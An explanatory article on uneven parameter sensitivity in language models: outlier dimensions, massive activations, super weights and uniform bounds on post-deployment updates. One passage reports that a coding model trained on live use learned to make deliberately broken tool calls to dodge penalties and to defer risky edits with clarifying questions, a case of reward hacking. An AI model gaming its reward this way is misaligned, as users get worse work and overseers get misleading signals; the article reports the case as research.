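# Outlier weights and uneven parameter sensitivity in large language models

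## What does it mean for some parameters to be more sensitive than others?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed while the model answers. Some weights affect the output much more than others. In many models, setting almost any single weight to zero makes no visible difference, but setting one particular "super weight" to zero reduces the output to gibberish. The internal vectors the model computes as it runs are also uneven, with a handful of positions holding values far larger than the rest.

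Uneven sensitivity matters when compressing a model, since compression rounds every weight a little. It also matters when limiting how far a model may change after its release. The simplest such limit allows every weight the same small change, but it is unclear how useful that limit is when some weights are so much more sensitive than others. The answer depends partly on what "sensitive" means, because the usual measures of sensitivity can give different results.

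Whether a parameter counts as sensitive also depends on which kind of failure we mean. A change to the weights can destroy a model's fluency, which anyone who reads a sentence of its output will notice. A change can also leave the model's prose intact but alter its behavior, so that it refuses fewer dangerous requests, for example, or flatters its users more. A test for lost fluency can easily miss these changes in behavior.

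### One layer of a transformer

Most major language models use the transformer design. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

A table first turns each token into a vector of d numbers (d is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, and each of its d coordinates is a hidden dimension. The layers then work on the stream one after another. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both follow the same rule:

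h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here h is the token's current vector and F is what the block computes. Because each block only adds to the stream, a very large value that an early block writes will stay there until a later block adds its opposite. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, so such a value can persist through many of them.

RMSNorm is a rescaling step that keeps each block's input at a standard size:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

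where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. Sun and colleagues leave it out, because the next matrix can absorb it.) Take a toy stream with d = 4 and h = (3, 4, 0, 0). The length is 5 and √4 is 2, so the block receives (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Now change the last entry to 1,000. The block receives roughly (0.006, 0.008, 0, 2): one huge coordinate has squeezed all the others to almost nothing.

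Information passes between tokens in the attention blocks, each of which contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, three matrices turn every token's normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies the softmax function, which converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. A further matrix combines the heads' outputs, and the block adds the result to the stream. Because the shares must add up to one, a head cannot give every token a share of zero.

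The feed-forward block handles each token separately. For a normalised input x it computes

F(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

The gate-projection W_gate and the up-projection W_up each turn the d numbers into a list that is typically three or four times as long. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The block multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙), and the down-projection W_down then turns the product back into d numbers for the residual stream.

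The entry in row k and column i of W_down determines how much of intermediate number i goes into hidden dimension k. If that weight changes by Δ, the block's output in dimension k changes by Δ times intermediate number i. Changing the weight by 0.001 therefore moves the output by only 0.00001 when the intermediate number is 0.01, but by 1 when it is 1,000. A weight's influence depends on what it multiplies as well as on its own size, so the influential weights can't be identified from the weight values alone.

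After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, then uses a final matrix and a softmax to turn it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Perplexity

In training, the penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token. Suppose the model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39 ≈ 4. This means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

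A single bad prediction can raise perplexity a lot. If the third probability falls from 1/8 to 1/8,000, perplexity rises from 4 to 40. A collapsed model predicts almost every token badly. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000.

Perplexity is thus a good test for lost fluency but a poor one for altered behaviour, because it measures only how well the model predicts a chosen body of text. A model could start to comply with requests it used to refuse and still predict encyclopedia articles as well as before.

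### Three measures of sensitivity

The loss L is the average penalty on some fixed set of text. The sensitivity of a weight θᵢ is how much L changes when θᵢ changes, and measures of sensitivity differ in how large a change in θᵢ they use.

The gradient, gᵢ = ∂L/∂θᵢ, is the slope of the loss along that one weight. For a tiny change Δ, the loss changes by about gᵢΔ. Training works by following these slopes downhill, though, so at a minimum they are all zero, and there the gradient says nothing about which weights are delicate. What remains is the curvature, that is, how steeply the valley rises on either side:

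L(θᵢ + Δ) − L(θᵢ) ≈ gᵢΔ + ½HᵢᵢΔ²

Hᵢᵢ is an entry on the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entries off the diagonal describe pairs of weights. They matter when many weights change at once, because two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. The full matrix is too large to write out for a large model, since seven billion weights would give about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), which looks for redundant blocks in models that combine vision, language and action, estimates the sum of the diagonal with a standard method that multiplies the Hessian by random vectors. Each product takes two rounds of backpropagation and can be computed without building the full matrix.

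Ablation, the bluntest of the three, means setting a weight to zero, running the model again, and recording how much the loss rises. This changes the weight by its full value, which may be large. It also requires a full run of the model for every weight, so researchers who want to prune a network often estimate the result instead. Removing θᵢ means Δ = −θᵢ, so the first term of the formula gives a change in loss of about −θᵢgᵢ. *Drop-Then-Recovery* scores whole blocks this way. It sums gradient times weight over several batches before taking the absolute value, so a weight whose removal would help on one batch and hurt on the next gets a low score.

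*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) argues for combining a weight's size with its gradient. Ranking by size alone can place a large weight that does nothing near the top, and ranking by gradient alone can do the same for a weight too small to have much effect. Raising a weight by 1% changes the loss by about 0.01 · θᵢgᵢ, so the product θᵢgᵢ also measures the effect of a proportional change.

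All of these estimates come from the neighbourhood of the current value, and removal can lead far outside it. A function of one variable is enough to show the trouble:

f(w) = 10 · e^(−w²/2)

The function f(w) peaks at 10 when w = 0 and falls to nearly zero on both sides. Suppose a model has three weights, each weight w adds f(w) to the loss, and training has left them at 1, 2 and 5.

| Value of the weight | Size of gradient | Curvature | Rise in loss on removal |
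|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.07 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 4.06 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 10.0 |

The most sensitive weight is different under each measure. The loss is so flat around the weight at 5 that its gradient and curvature are both negligible, yet removing it does the most harm. Even the formula that combines gradient and curvature predicts that removing it will raise the loss by only about 0.012, which is about 800 times too little. But if each of the three weights moves just 0.1 towards zero, the ranking by removal reverses. The weight at 1 then adds 0.6 to the loss, the weight at 2 adds 0.3, and the weight at 5 adds 0.00002.

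Real networks are more complicated than this sum of neat hills, and only experiments can show how closely they resemble it. But the example is a reason to interpret the most dramatic findings about super weights carefully, because they come from ablation. Those findings show that a model breaks when a weight is set to zero, which doesn't establish what happens when the same weight changes by one percent.

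### Online updates and the uniform bound

Developers used to leave a model's weights unchanged between versions. Some now change them continually based on how the model is used. An online update is any such change after deployment, whatever method produced it. It changes the weights from θ to θ + u, where u has one entry for each weight.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post of 26 March 2026 on Cursor's research blog, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how the company trained its model Composer on live use. Cursor is a coding tool now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. In each training cycle, which took about five hours, the team collected billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turned them into reward signals. They then computed an adjustment to all the model's weights, tested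 the new version for significant regressions, and deployed it if the results were good. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

The same post reports that the team at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Since broken calls never led to a penalty, Composer learned to make them on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. The model stayed fluent in both cases, so a check on perplexity would probably not have caught these changes in behaviour.

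Now suppose that someone wants a limit on such updates which holds whatever the users do. The uniform per-parameter bound is the plainest candidate. Take a reference version θ⁰, normally the one that passed its safety tests, let Δθᵢ = θᵢ − θᵢ⁰ be the distance that weight i has moved from it, and require

|Δθᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

With ε = 0.01, a weight that started at 0.80 must stay between 0.79 and 0.81. Geometrically, the permitted models fill a box with equal sides centred on the reference model. The developer enforces this limit by clipping any weight that leaves its interval to the nearest endpoint.

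The choice of reference matters because a similar rule can compare each version with the one before it, which limits each step but lets the steps add up. An update every five hours makes 1,752 updates a year. If each can move a weight by at most 0.0001, the weight can end the year 0.175 from where it began if all the steps go in the same direction. If every step is full size but in a random direction, the typical distance is about 0.004. A limit on total drift prevents the first case however many updates there are, but it becomes a limit per step if the developer resets the reference to the newest version after every release.

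A rule of this kind is attractive to an assurer, whether a regulator, an auditor or the developer's own safety team, because checking it takes only one subtraction per weight and a search for the largest difference. The assurer does not have to run the model or see the training data, which may contain users' private code. Without a guarantee in advance, according to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), an updated model needs a complete re-evaluation before safety-critical use, which is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or requires data that the evaluator cannot get. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses a similar problem for medical devices that contain AI. It recommends that manufacturers describe their planned changes in advance,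 along with the methods for developing, validating and implementing them and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has reviewed such a plan as part of a marketing submission, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also restrict weights to a box, and their limits apply whatever data or algorithm produced the update. But they compute the box from a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, and prove that the models inside it meet that requirement. When they have only a sample of the data, this guarantee has a small probability of error. The box can be wider for some weights than for others. With a uniform bound, someone picks ε directly, and any assurance about the model's behaviour needs a separate argument.

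## Which hidden dimensions carry outsized influence, and how was this found?

Researchers noticed uneven sensitivity in hidden dimensions several years before they traced it to single weights. The first experiments date from 2021 to 2024. Most of the models tested are now obsolete, but current studies still use the same definitions and methods. The experiments also started a dispute about whether large models inevitably develop such dimensions. The answer affects how far findings about one model apply to others.

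### Two dimensions in BERT

By 2021, several teams had shown that removing 30 to 40% of a transformer's weights caused little loss. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found an exception in BERT, an early Google model that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words. Each layer of BERT ends with LayerNorm, a relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. It then multiplies each hidden dimension k by a learned scaling factor γₖ and adds a learned bias βₖ.

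The team looked for dimensions where both numbers lay at least three standard deviations from their layer's average in at least half of the layers. Two of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base qualified, 308 and 381. The team set γ and β to zero for both dimensions in all 12 layers, which changes only 48 individual weights out of 110 million. But this makes LayerNorm output zero in those dimensions for every token, so the experiment in effect removes two whole hidden dimensions.

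Disabling two outlier dimensions in BERT, a change to 48 weights, raised its average loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, rose from about 10 to about 93. Disabling two random dimensions instead gave an average loss of 2.31 over 1,000 draws. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, disabling the outlier dimensions cut accuracy from 84.1% to 56.2%, while disabling random pairs made almost no difference. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, changing 48 weights raised the loss even more, from 1.99 to 7.85.

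The size of these weights explains only part of the effect. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest biases in BERT-base and their scaling factors, also 48 weights, the penalty reached only 3.42. Disabling the outlier dimensions did more harm because they occupy the same position in layer after layer. Disabling several dimensions together can also cause damage that disabling one alone does not. In GPT-2, disabling one outlier dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

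BERT could largely learn to do without these dimensions if it was trained further after losing them. The team got the MNLI figures by training models on the task and then disabling the dimensions. When they disabled both dimensions before that training, scores across the tasks ended up only 0.7 to 2.9 points below normal. So the harm came from removing something that the rest of the network had learned to rely on.

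Kovaleva and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker could degrade a model this way, and that its owner might be slow to notice because the model still partly works. For example, a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 84% to 56% still returns a valid label every time. They recommended comparing the deployed file's checksum with a stored one. This would catch any unauthorised change, but it doesn't help when the owner changes the weights on purpose.

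### Are common words the cause?

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment over five training runs and got nearly the same result on MNLI, a fall from 84.5% to 58.4%. They also compared the values in the two dimensions with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much stronger than for random dimensions, though it varied by layer. With the two dimensions disabled, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often. Most tokens' attention to punctuation and special marker tokens also largely disappeared.

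To test whether token frequency causes the outliers or only correlates with them, the team trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence. Disabling that model's worst outlier dimension cut its MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second model's text had only one separator per 256 tokens, roughly a tenth as many. For the third model, the team kept the separators but replaced about half the occurrences of common words with random rare ones. Disabling this model's worst outlier dimension lowered its accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

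The third model supports the frequency explanation, but the second fits it less well. The second model had far fewer separators, yet its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4%, the largest drop of the three. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model depended more heavily on its outlier because it had only one. They also concede that scrambling the common words made the third model worse overall, which could account for part of its apparent robustness. Word frequency probably contributes to outlier dimensions, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

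### Seven dimensions in models of up to 13 billion parameters

BERT-base is tiny by later standards. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, examined ten text-generating models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to run large models with 8-bit integers, and a few huge activations were ruining the precision of all the others. (Their solution was to keep the affected dimensions at 16 bits.)

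LLM.int8() counted a hidden dimension as an outlier if its activations had a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. The paper chose 6 because handling every dimension that reached it separately was enough to stop 8-bit rounding from degrading the model. It set the other two thresholds so that the smallest model tested would have exactly one outlier. By this definition, no model tested had more than seven outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total.

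To measure how the outlier dimensions affect attention, the team set them to zero just before the attention block, one layer at a time, and passed the original values on to the next layer so that errors could not build up. To measure the effect on prediction, they let the altered values continue through the whole model. As a control, they repeated both procedures with the same number of randomly chosen ordinary dimensions.

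| Dimensions set to zero | Largest attention share, on average | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers (at most 7) | Falls from about 40% to about 20% | 600–1,000% |
| Random (7) | Falls by 0.02–0.3% | 0.1% |

A rise of 600 to 1,000% would take a perplexity of 12 to between 84 and 132. That is severe damage, but a model guessing uniformly would score far higher, in the tens of thousands.

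As model size increased from 6 billion to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. Standard 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a 2,048-token passage produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six hidden dimensions.

Dettmers and colleagues concluded that model size was only one of several factors in the emergence of outliers, although many later papers cite 6.7 billion parameters as the point where outliers "emerge". When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity rather than size, the jump became a smooth curve, and the number of outlier dimensions rose steadily as the models got better at prediction. Differences in data and training could also explain some of the jump, because the 6-billion model is GPT-J, from the research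 group EleutherAI, while the 6.7-billion model is from Meta.

### The dispute about scale

Meta's OPT-175B lost much of its ability under simple 8-bit rounding, while BLOOM-176B, an open model of almost the same size, held up fairly well. This suggests that size alone doesn't produce outliers. To explain the difference, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained a series of 6-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same architecture, changing only the training settings. They then rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits and measured how much performance dropped on eight tasks.

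Models trained with a strong weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, lost 0.09% of their performance, compared with 1.36% at 0.001. Limiting the size of the gradients also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made things worse, as did training in fp16, a 16-bit number format with a narrower range than bf16. The team then used the best settings to train a model with 52 billion parameters, nearly eight times the supposed threshold. On three of the tasks it lost 0.01% on average, whereas the comparable OPT-66B had lost about 42%.

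The 52-billion-parameter model shows that large models need not develop troublesome outliers. The evidence for particular settings is weaker, since weight decay changed the result by little more than one percentage point, and OPT-66B differs from the new model in many other ways. Ahmadian and colleagues also measured tolerance to rounding rather than the effect of removing dimensions. A model can tolerate small errors everywhere and still contain dimensions whose removal would severely damage it. None of their 6-billion-parameter variants had an outlier dimension by the threshold of 6, and the looser definitions they tried did not clearly track sensitivity to rounding.

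### Massive activations: zero versus the mean

An outlier dimension is large for many tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described rarer and more extreme individual values, which appear on one or two tokens and are far larger than everything else in the residual stream. (This is Mingjie Sun, not the Sun of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.) They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state.

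In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median activation is 0.2. Massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one input to a particular feed-forward block controls whether they appear. Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 definition of outlier dimensions to the same model and found ten, which did not include 1415 or 2533.

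Their main experiment changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and then let the model run as usual. Setting them to zero raised Llama 2 13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, and the 7B model's perplexity overflowed to infinity. The 7B model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect.

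A second version of the experiment replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 for the 7B model and 4.88 for the 13B model, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 points.

To see what the contrast means, write a massive activation on a given text as

a = μ + δ

where μ is its average over many texts and δ is the part that depends on this one. Setting a to zero removes both parts. Setting it to μ removes only δ, which turns out to cost nothing, so all the damage from zeroing comes from losing μ. The activation tells later layers nothing about the text, but they need the constant to be there. It works like a bias, the fixed number b in a formula such as y = Wx + b, except that the model has to produce it afresh on every run.

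The two interventions also differ in size. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its average typically changes it by about 5%. Zeroing changes it by 100% and puts it 18 standard deviations from its average. The model therefore fails without this activation but still works when it is off by a few percent. The experiment doesn't show where between 5% and 100% the model starts to fail.

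Other models don't all respond in the same way. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions on a wide range of models, this time with the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
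| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Mistral's result is far worse than uniform guessing, so the damaged model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. The damage barely affects Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B. The team found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, the successor to one of the models that collapsed.

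Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. They saw a weak tendency for collapse to be more common in models whose massive activations rise sharply within the first few layers and then stay level. This may be because the intervention acts at a single layer, so a model that builds up its large values in several steps could restore some of what it removed.

### Maximum activations in recent open models

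Most of the evidence so far is about models from 2024 or earlier. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 newer models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and recorded each model's largest activation. Twenty of the 24 still have massive activations by the 2024 definition. In 22 of the 24, the largest activation is in the residual stream.

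The largest activation varies widely between models. It is 696,320 in Google's Gemma 3 27B but 132 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has a similar total size. Within a family, larger models usually have larger maxima, but the maximum can fall in a new generation. It rose from 30,848 in Qwen2.5-32B to 35,328 in Qwen3-32B, then fell to about 1,850 in Qwen3.5-27B. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size, though Chen and colleagues compared only two such pairs. These results suggest that training and design matter at least as much as size.

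The survey measured activations without removing any, so a large maximum does not show that a model is fragile. Activations in the Gemma 3 family can exceed 65,504, the largest number fp16 can represent, yet Gemma 3 12B degraded the least of the models in the table above when its massive activations were set to zero.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained small models with different amounts of weight decay. They found that the peak size of the massive activation scales roughly as one over the square root of the weight-decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halves the peak. This is more direct evidence than the 2023 experiments gave that a training setting controls the size of extreme activations, but the models were far smaller than those in the original dispute.

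The same study shows that chance determines which dimensions become extreme. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m, an open research model, that differ only in the random seed used for training. The three largest dimensions on the token with the massive activations were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, these three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so until training ended. A developer therefore can't identify the sensitive dimensions from a model's architecture and has to find them again after each training run. A small sample of text may be enough to find them, since the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

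## What happens when a single weight is removed?

Massive activations appear suddenly in the output of one early layer. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced them to individual weights in that layer. They found that setting one of a model's billions of weights to zero could leave the model unable to write a sentence.

### Llama-7B without one weight

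The main experiment used Llama-7B, from the first generation of Meta's Llama models. Its super weight is

layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]

This is the weight's address in Hugging Face's library. The library counts layers from zero, so layers[2] is the third layer, and mlp.down_proj is the down-projection of its feed-forward block. The weight is in row 3968 and column 7003 of that matrix, so it multiplies intermediate value 7003 and adds the result to hidden dimension 3968.

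The intact model continued "My favorite condiment is" with "mustard. I love the taste". With the super weight set to zero, it produced punctuation mixed with Greek and Chinese characters.

Yu and colleagues then measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and general web text, and accuracy on seven standard tests. Six of the tests are multiple choice, and in the seventh, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. As a control, the team kept the super weight and removed 7,000 of the largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight.

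| Llama-7B | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, web text | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| 7,000 large weights removed instead | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% | 69.9% |

Guessing would score around 30% on average, so the damaged model had lost nearly all of its measurable ability. It kept a little on some multiple-choice tests. It scored 39.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, where guessing gives about 25%. It got almost nothing right on LAMBADA, where it had to supply a word instead of choosing from a list.

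The control shows that the super weight's size doesn't explain its importance. Removing thousands of large weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the super weight, which is not the largest, lowered it by 35 points.

### How the search works

To find such a weight, Yu and colleagues look for its effect on the model's activations. Each search takes only one run of the model, whereas removing seven billion weights one at a time would be impractical.

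Let X_ik be intermediate number k for token i, just before the down-projection. Let W_jk be the weight in row j and column k. The down-projection's output for that token in hidden dimension j is then

Y_ij = Σₖ X_ik W_jk

Normally this is a sum of thousands of small terms. But if one intermediate number and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than the others, their product dominates the sum:

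Y_ij ≈ X_ik W_jk

In a toy block with only four intermediate numbers, (0.3, −0.5, 400, 0.2), row j of the down-projection might be (0.02, −0.01, 2.5, 0.03). The output in dimension j is then 0.006 + 0.005 + 1,000 + 0.006, or about 1,000, nearly all of it from the third term. If the third weight were an ordinary 0.01, the same input would produce only about 4. The position of the input spike therefore gives the large weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. Dividing the output spike by the input spike gives the weight's approximate value, 1,000 / 400 = 2.5.

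The search needs both spikes. An output of 1,000 could also come from thousands of modest terms that happen to have the same sign, and then no single weight would be responsible. The full procedure is:

1. Run the model on one short prompt and record the largest value entering and leaving the down-projection in every layer.
2. Find a layer where both values spike. In Llama-7B this is layer 2.
3. Read off the two positions. The input spike is at intermediate number 7003 and the output spike is in hidden dimension 3968, so the candidate is the weight at [3968, 7003].
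4. Set that weight to zero and run the model again. If very large activations remain, repeat the search until they have mostly gone.

(A figure caption in the paper swaps "row" and "column". The order given here matches the formula and the published addresses.)

A candidate weight still has to be removed to confirm that it matters. The paper's code flags a weight when the input and output of the same down-projection both exceed 50, according to Wesel (2025) in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company Ceramic's blog. Wesel ran an adapted version on several mixture-of-experts models and found that some spikes occurred only with the code's demonstration prompt, a sentence about Apple, and disappeared from the average over 100 varied prompts. Wesel also found that removing many of the flagged weights did no harm.

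*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) also examines whether a single prompt is enough to find these weights. The researchers, at Amazon Web Services, ran OLMo-1B, a small open research model, on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they listed the weights behind the largest spikes in the down-projections. Fifty-eight positions appeared at least once, and nine appeared for all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent position appeared for only 63% of them. The list stopped changing after about 100 passages.

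The spikes at the nine constant positions must reflect something built into the model, at least for encyclopedia text, the only kind tested. The consistency test didn't involve removing weights, so it doesn't show how many of the nine spikes are critical. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1, whereas the nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12.

### Where the super weights are

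Yu and colleagues published the coordinates they found in nine models. Every one is in a down-projection.

| Model | Layer (from zero) | Hidden dimension (row) | Intermediate number (column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 5633 | 12817, 17439 |
| | 10 | 5633 | 14386 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
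| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 1 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 1 | 269 | 7467 |
| | 2 | 269 | 8275 |
| | 7 | 269 | 453 |
| | 24 | 269 | 2300 |
| Phi-3 mini | 2 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808 |
| | 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 2723 |

No model has more than six super weights. When a model has several, they usually write to the same hidden dimension, even from different layers. All four in OLMo 7B write to dimension 269, for example. Microsoft's Phi-3 mini is the exception, with two intermediate numbers that each feed the same three dimensions. The paper describes super weights as always being in an early layer, but its table includes one in layer 24 of the 32-layer OLMo 7B.

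The entry for Llama 2 7B agrees with earlier work that found massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of that model. It also agrees with *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, in which An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for extreme values in the model's weights and activations. They found unusually large down-projection weights in the second layer (layer 1 when counting from zero) and showed that these amplify the same two dimensions. They also found very large down-projection weights in the last two layers, where Yu and colleagues list no super weight.

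Fine-tuning does not seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B and the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B have super weights at the same coordinates as the original models. A developer who has located a model's super weights may therefore not need to search again after every small update, although two models are little evidence for a general rule.

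### Is the massive activation the whole story?

Removing Llama-7B's super weight shrank its massive activation by 75%, which confirms that this weight produces most of it. The model may collapse because later layers depend on that activation. To test this, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation to its normal value in the layer where it first appears.

The restored model was better but still badly damaged. Its average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, and the paper estimates this recovers about 42% of the lost quality. On LAMBADA it scored only 12.8%, compared with 73.5% for the intact model.

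Even 42% may be too high, because two of the restored model's seven published test scores look like copying errors. Its scores on HellaSwag (56.93%) and Winogrande (70.01%) match the intact model's to two decimal places, while its other five scores are all far below the intact model's. Without HellaSwag and Winogrande, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell only from 1,211 to 721, which undoes about a tenth of the rise in the average penalty per token.

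So the super weight must also affect the model in another way. For every token, it multiplies intermediate number 7003 and adds the result to dimension 3968. The experiment restored the huge value but not the smaller contributions to other tokens, whose loss may account for much of the remaining damage.

Removing the super weight also changed which words Llama-7B predicted. On average over 500 LAMBADA passages, "the" became about twice as likely, a full stop about five times as likely, and a comma about ten times as likely. Words with more specific meanings became much less likely. Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B changed in the same direction. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

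BERT's predictions also shifted towards common words when researchers disabled its outlier dimensions. In both cases, the damaged model seems to retain information about word frequency but lose much of its ability to use context. This probably explains why Llama-7B's perplexity rose to 1,211 and not to the 32,000 that uniform guessing would give.

Yu and colleagues had expected the removal to also disrupt attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive much of the attention whatever their content, but the sinks persisted. However, Wesel found that removing the super weights from a mixture-of-experts model in the Qwen3 family reduced attention to the first token, so the connection between super weights and attention sinks may differ between models.

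Training other weights can repair most of the damage from removing a super weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a post by an independent researcher, describes setting one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, at [1764, 1710], to zero. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884, and the model fell into loops such as "The ocean. The ocean. the. the". The researcher then froze everything else and trained a correction to the weight's row, using the intact model's predictions as the target. After 400 training steps on a laptop processor, perplexity fell to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the rise in average penalty (the logarithm of perplexity).

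The correction changed many entries of the row instead of only restoring the removed weight, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model significantly worse. The model therefore depends on the effect of this weight, but other combinations of values in the same row can also produce that effect.

### How far can a super weight move?

Setting a weight to zero is a much larger change than a uniform per-parameter bound would normally allow. A diagram in the paper labels Llama-7B's super weight −1.9. If that is its actual value, setting it to zero changes it by 1.9, which is 190 times the maximum change allowed by a bound of ε = 0.01.

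Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weight by factors between 0 and 3. At zero, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. But Llama-7B's average accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal when the weight was between roughly half and three times its normal value. The larger Llama models were similarly stable over the ranges the paper plots in detail, which are 1 to 3 times the normal value for the 13B model and 0.8 to 1.4 times for the 30B model.

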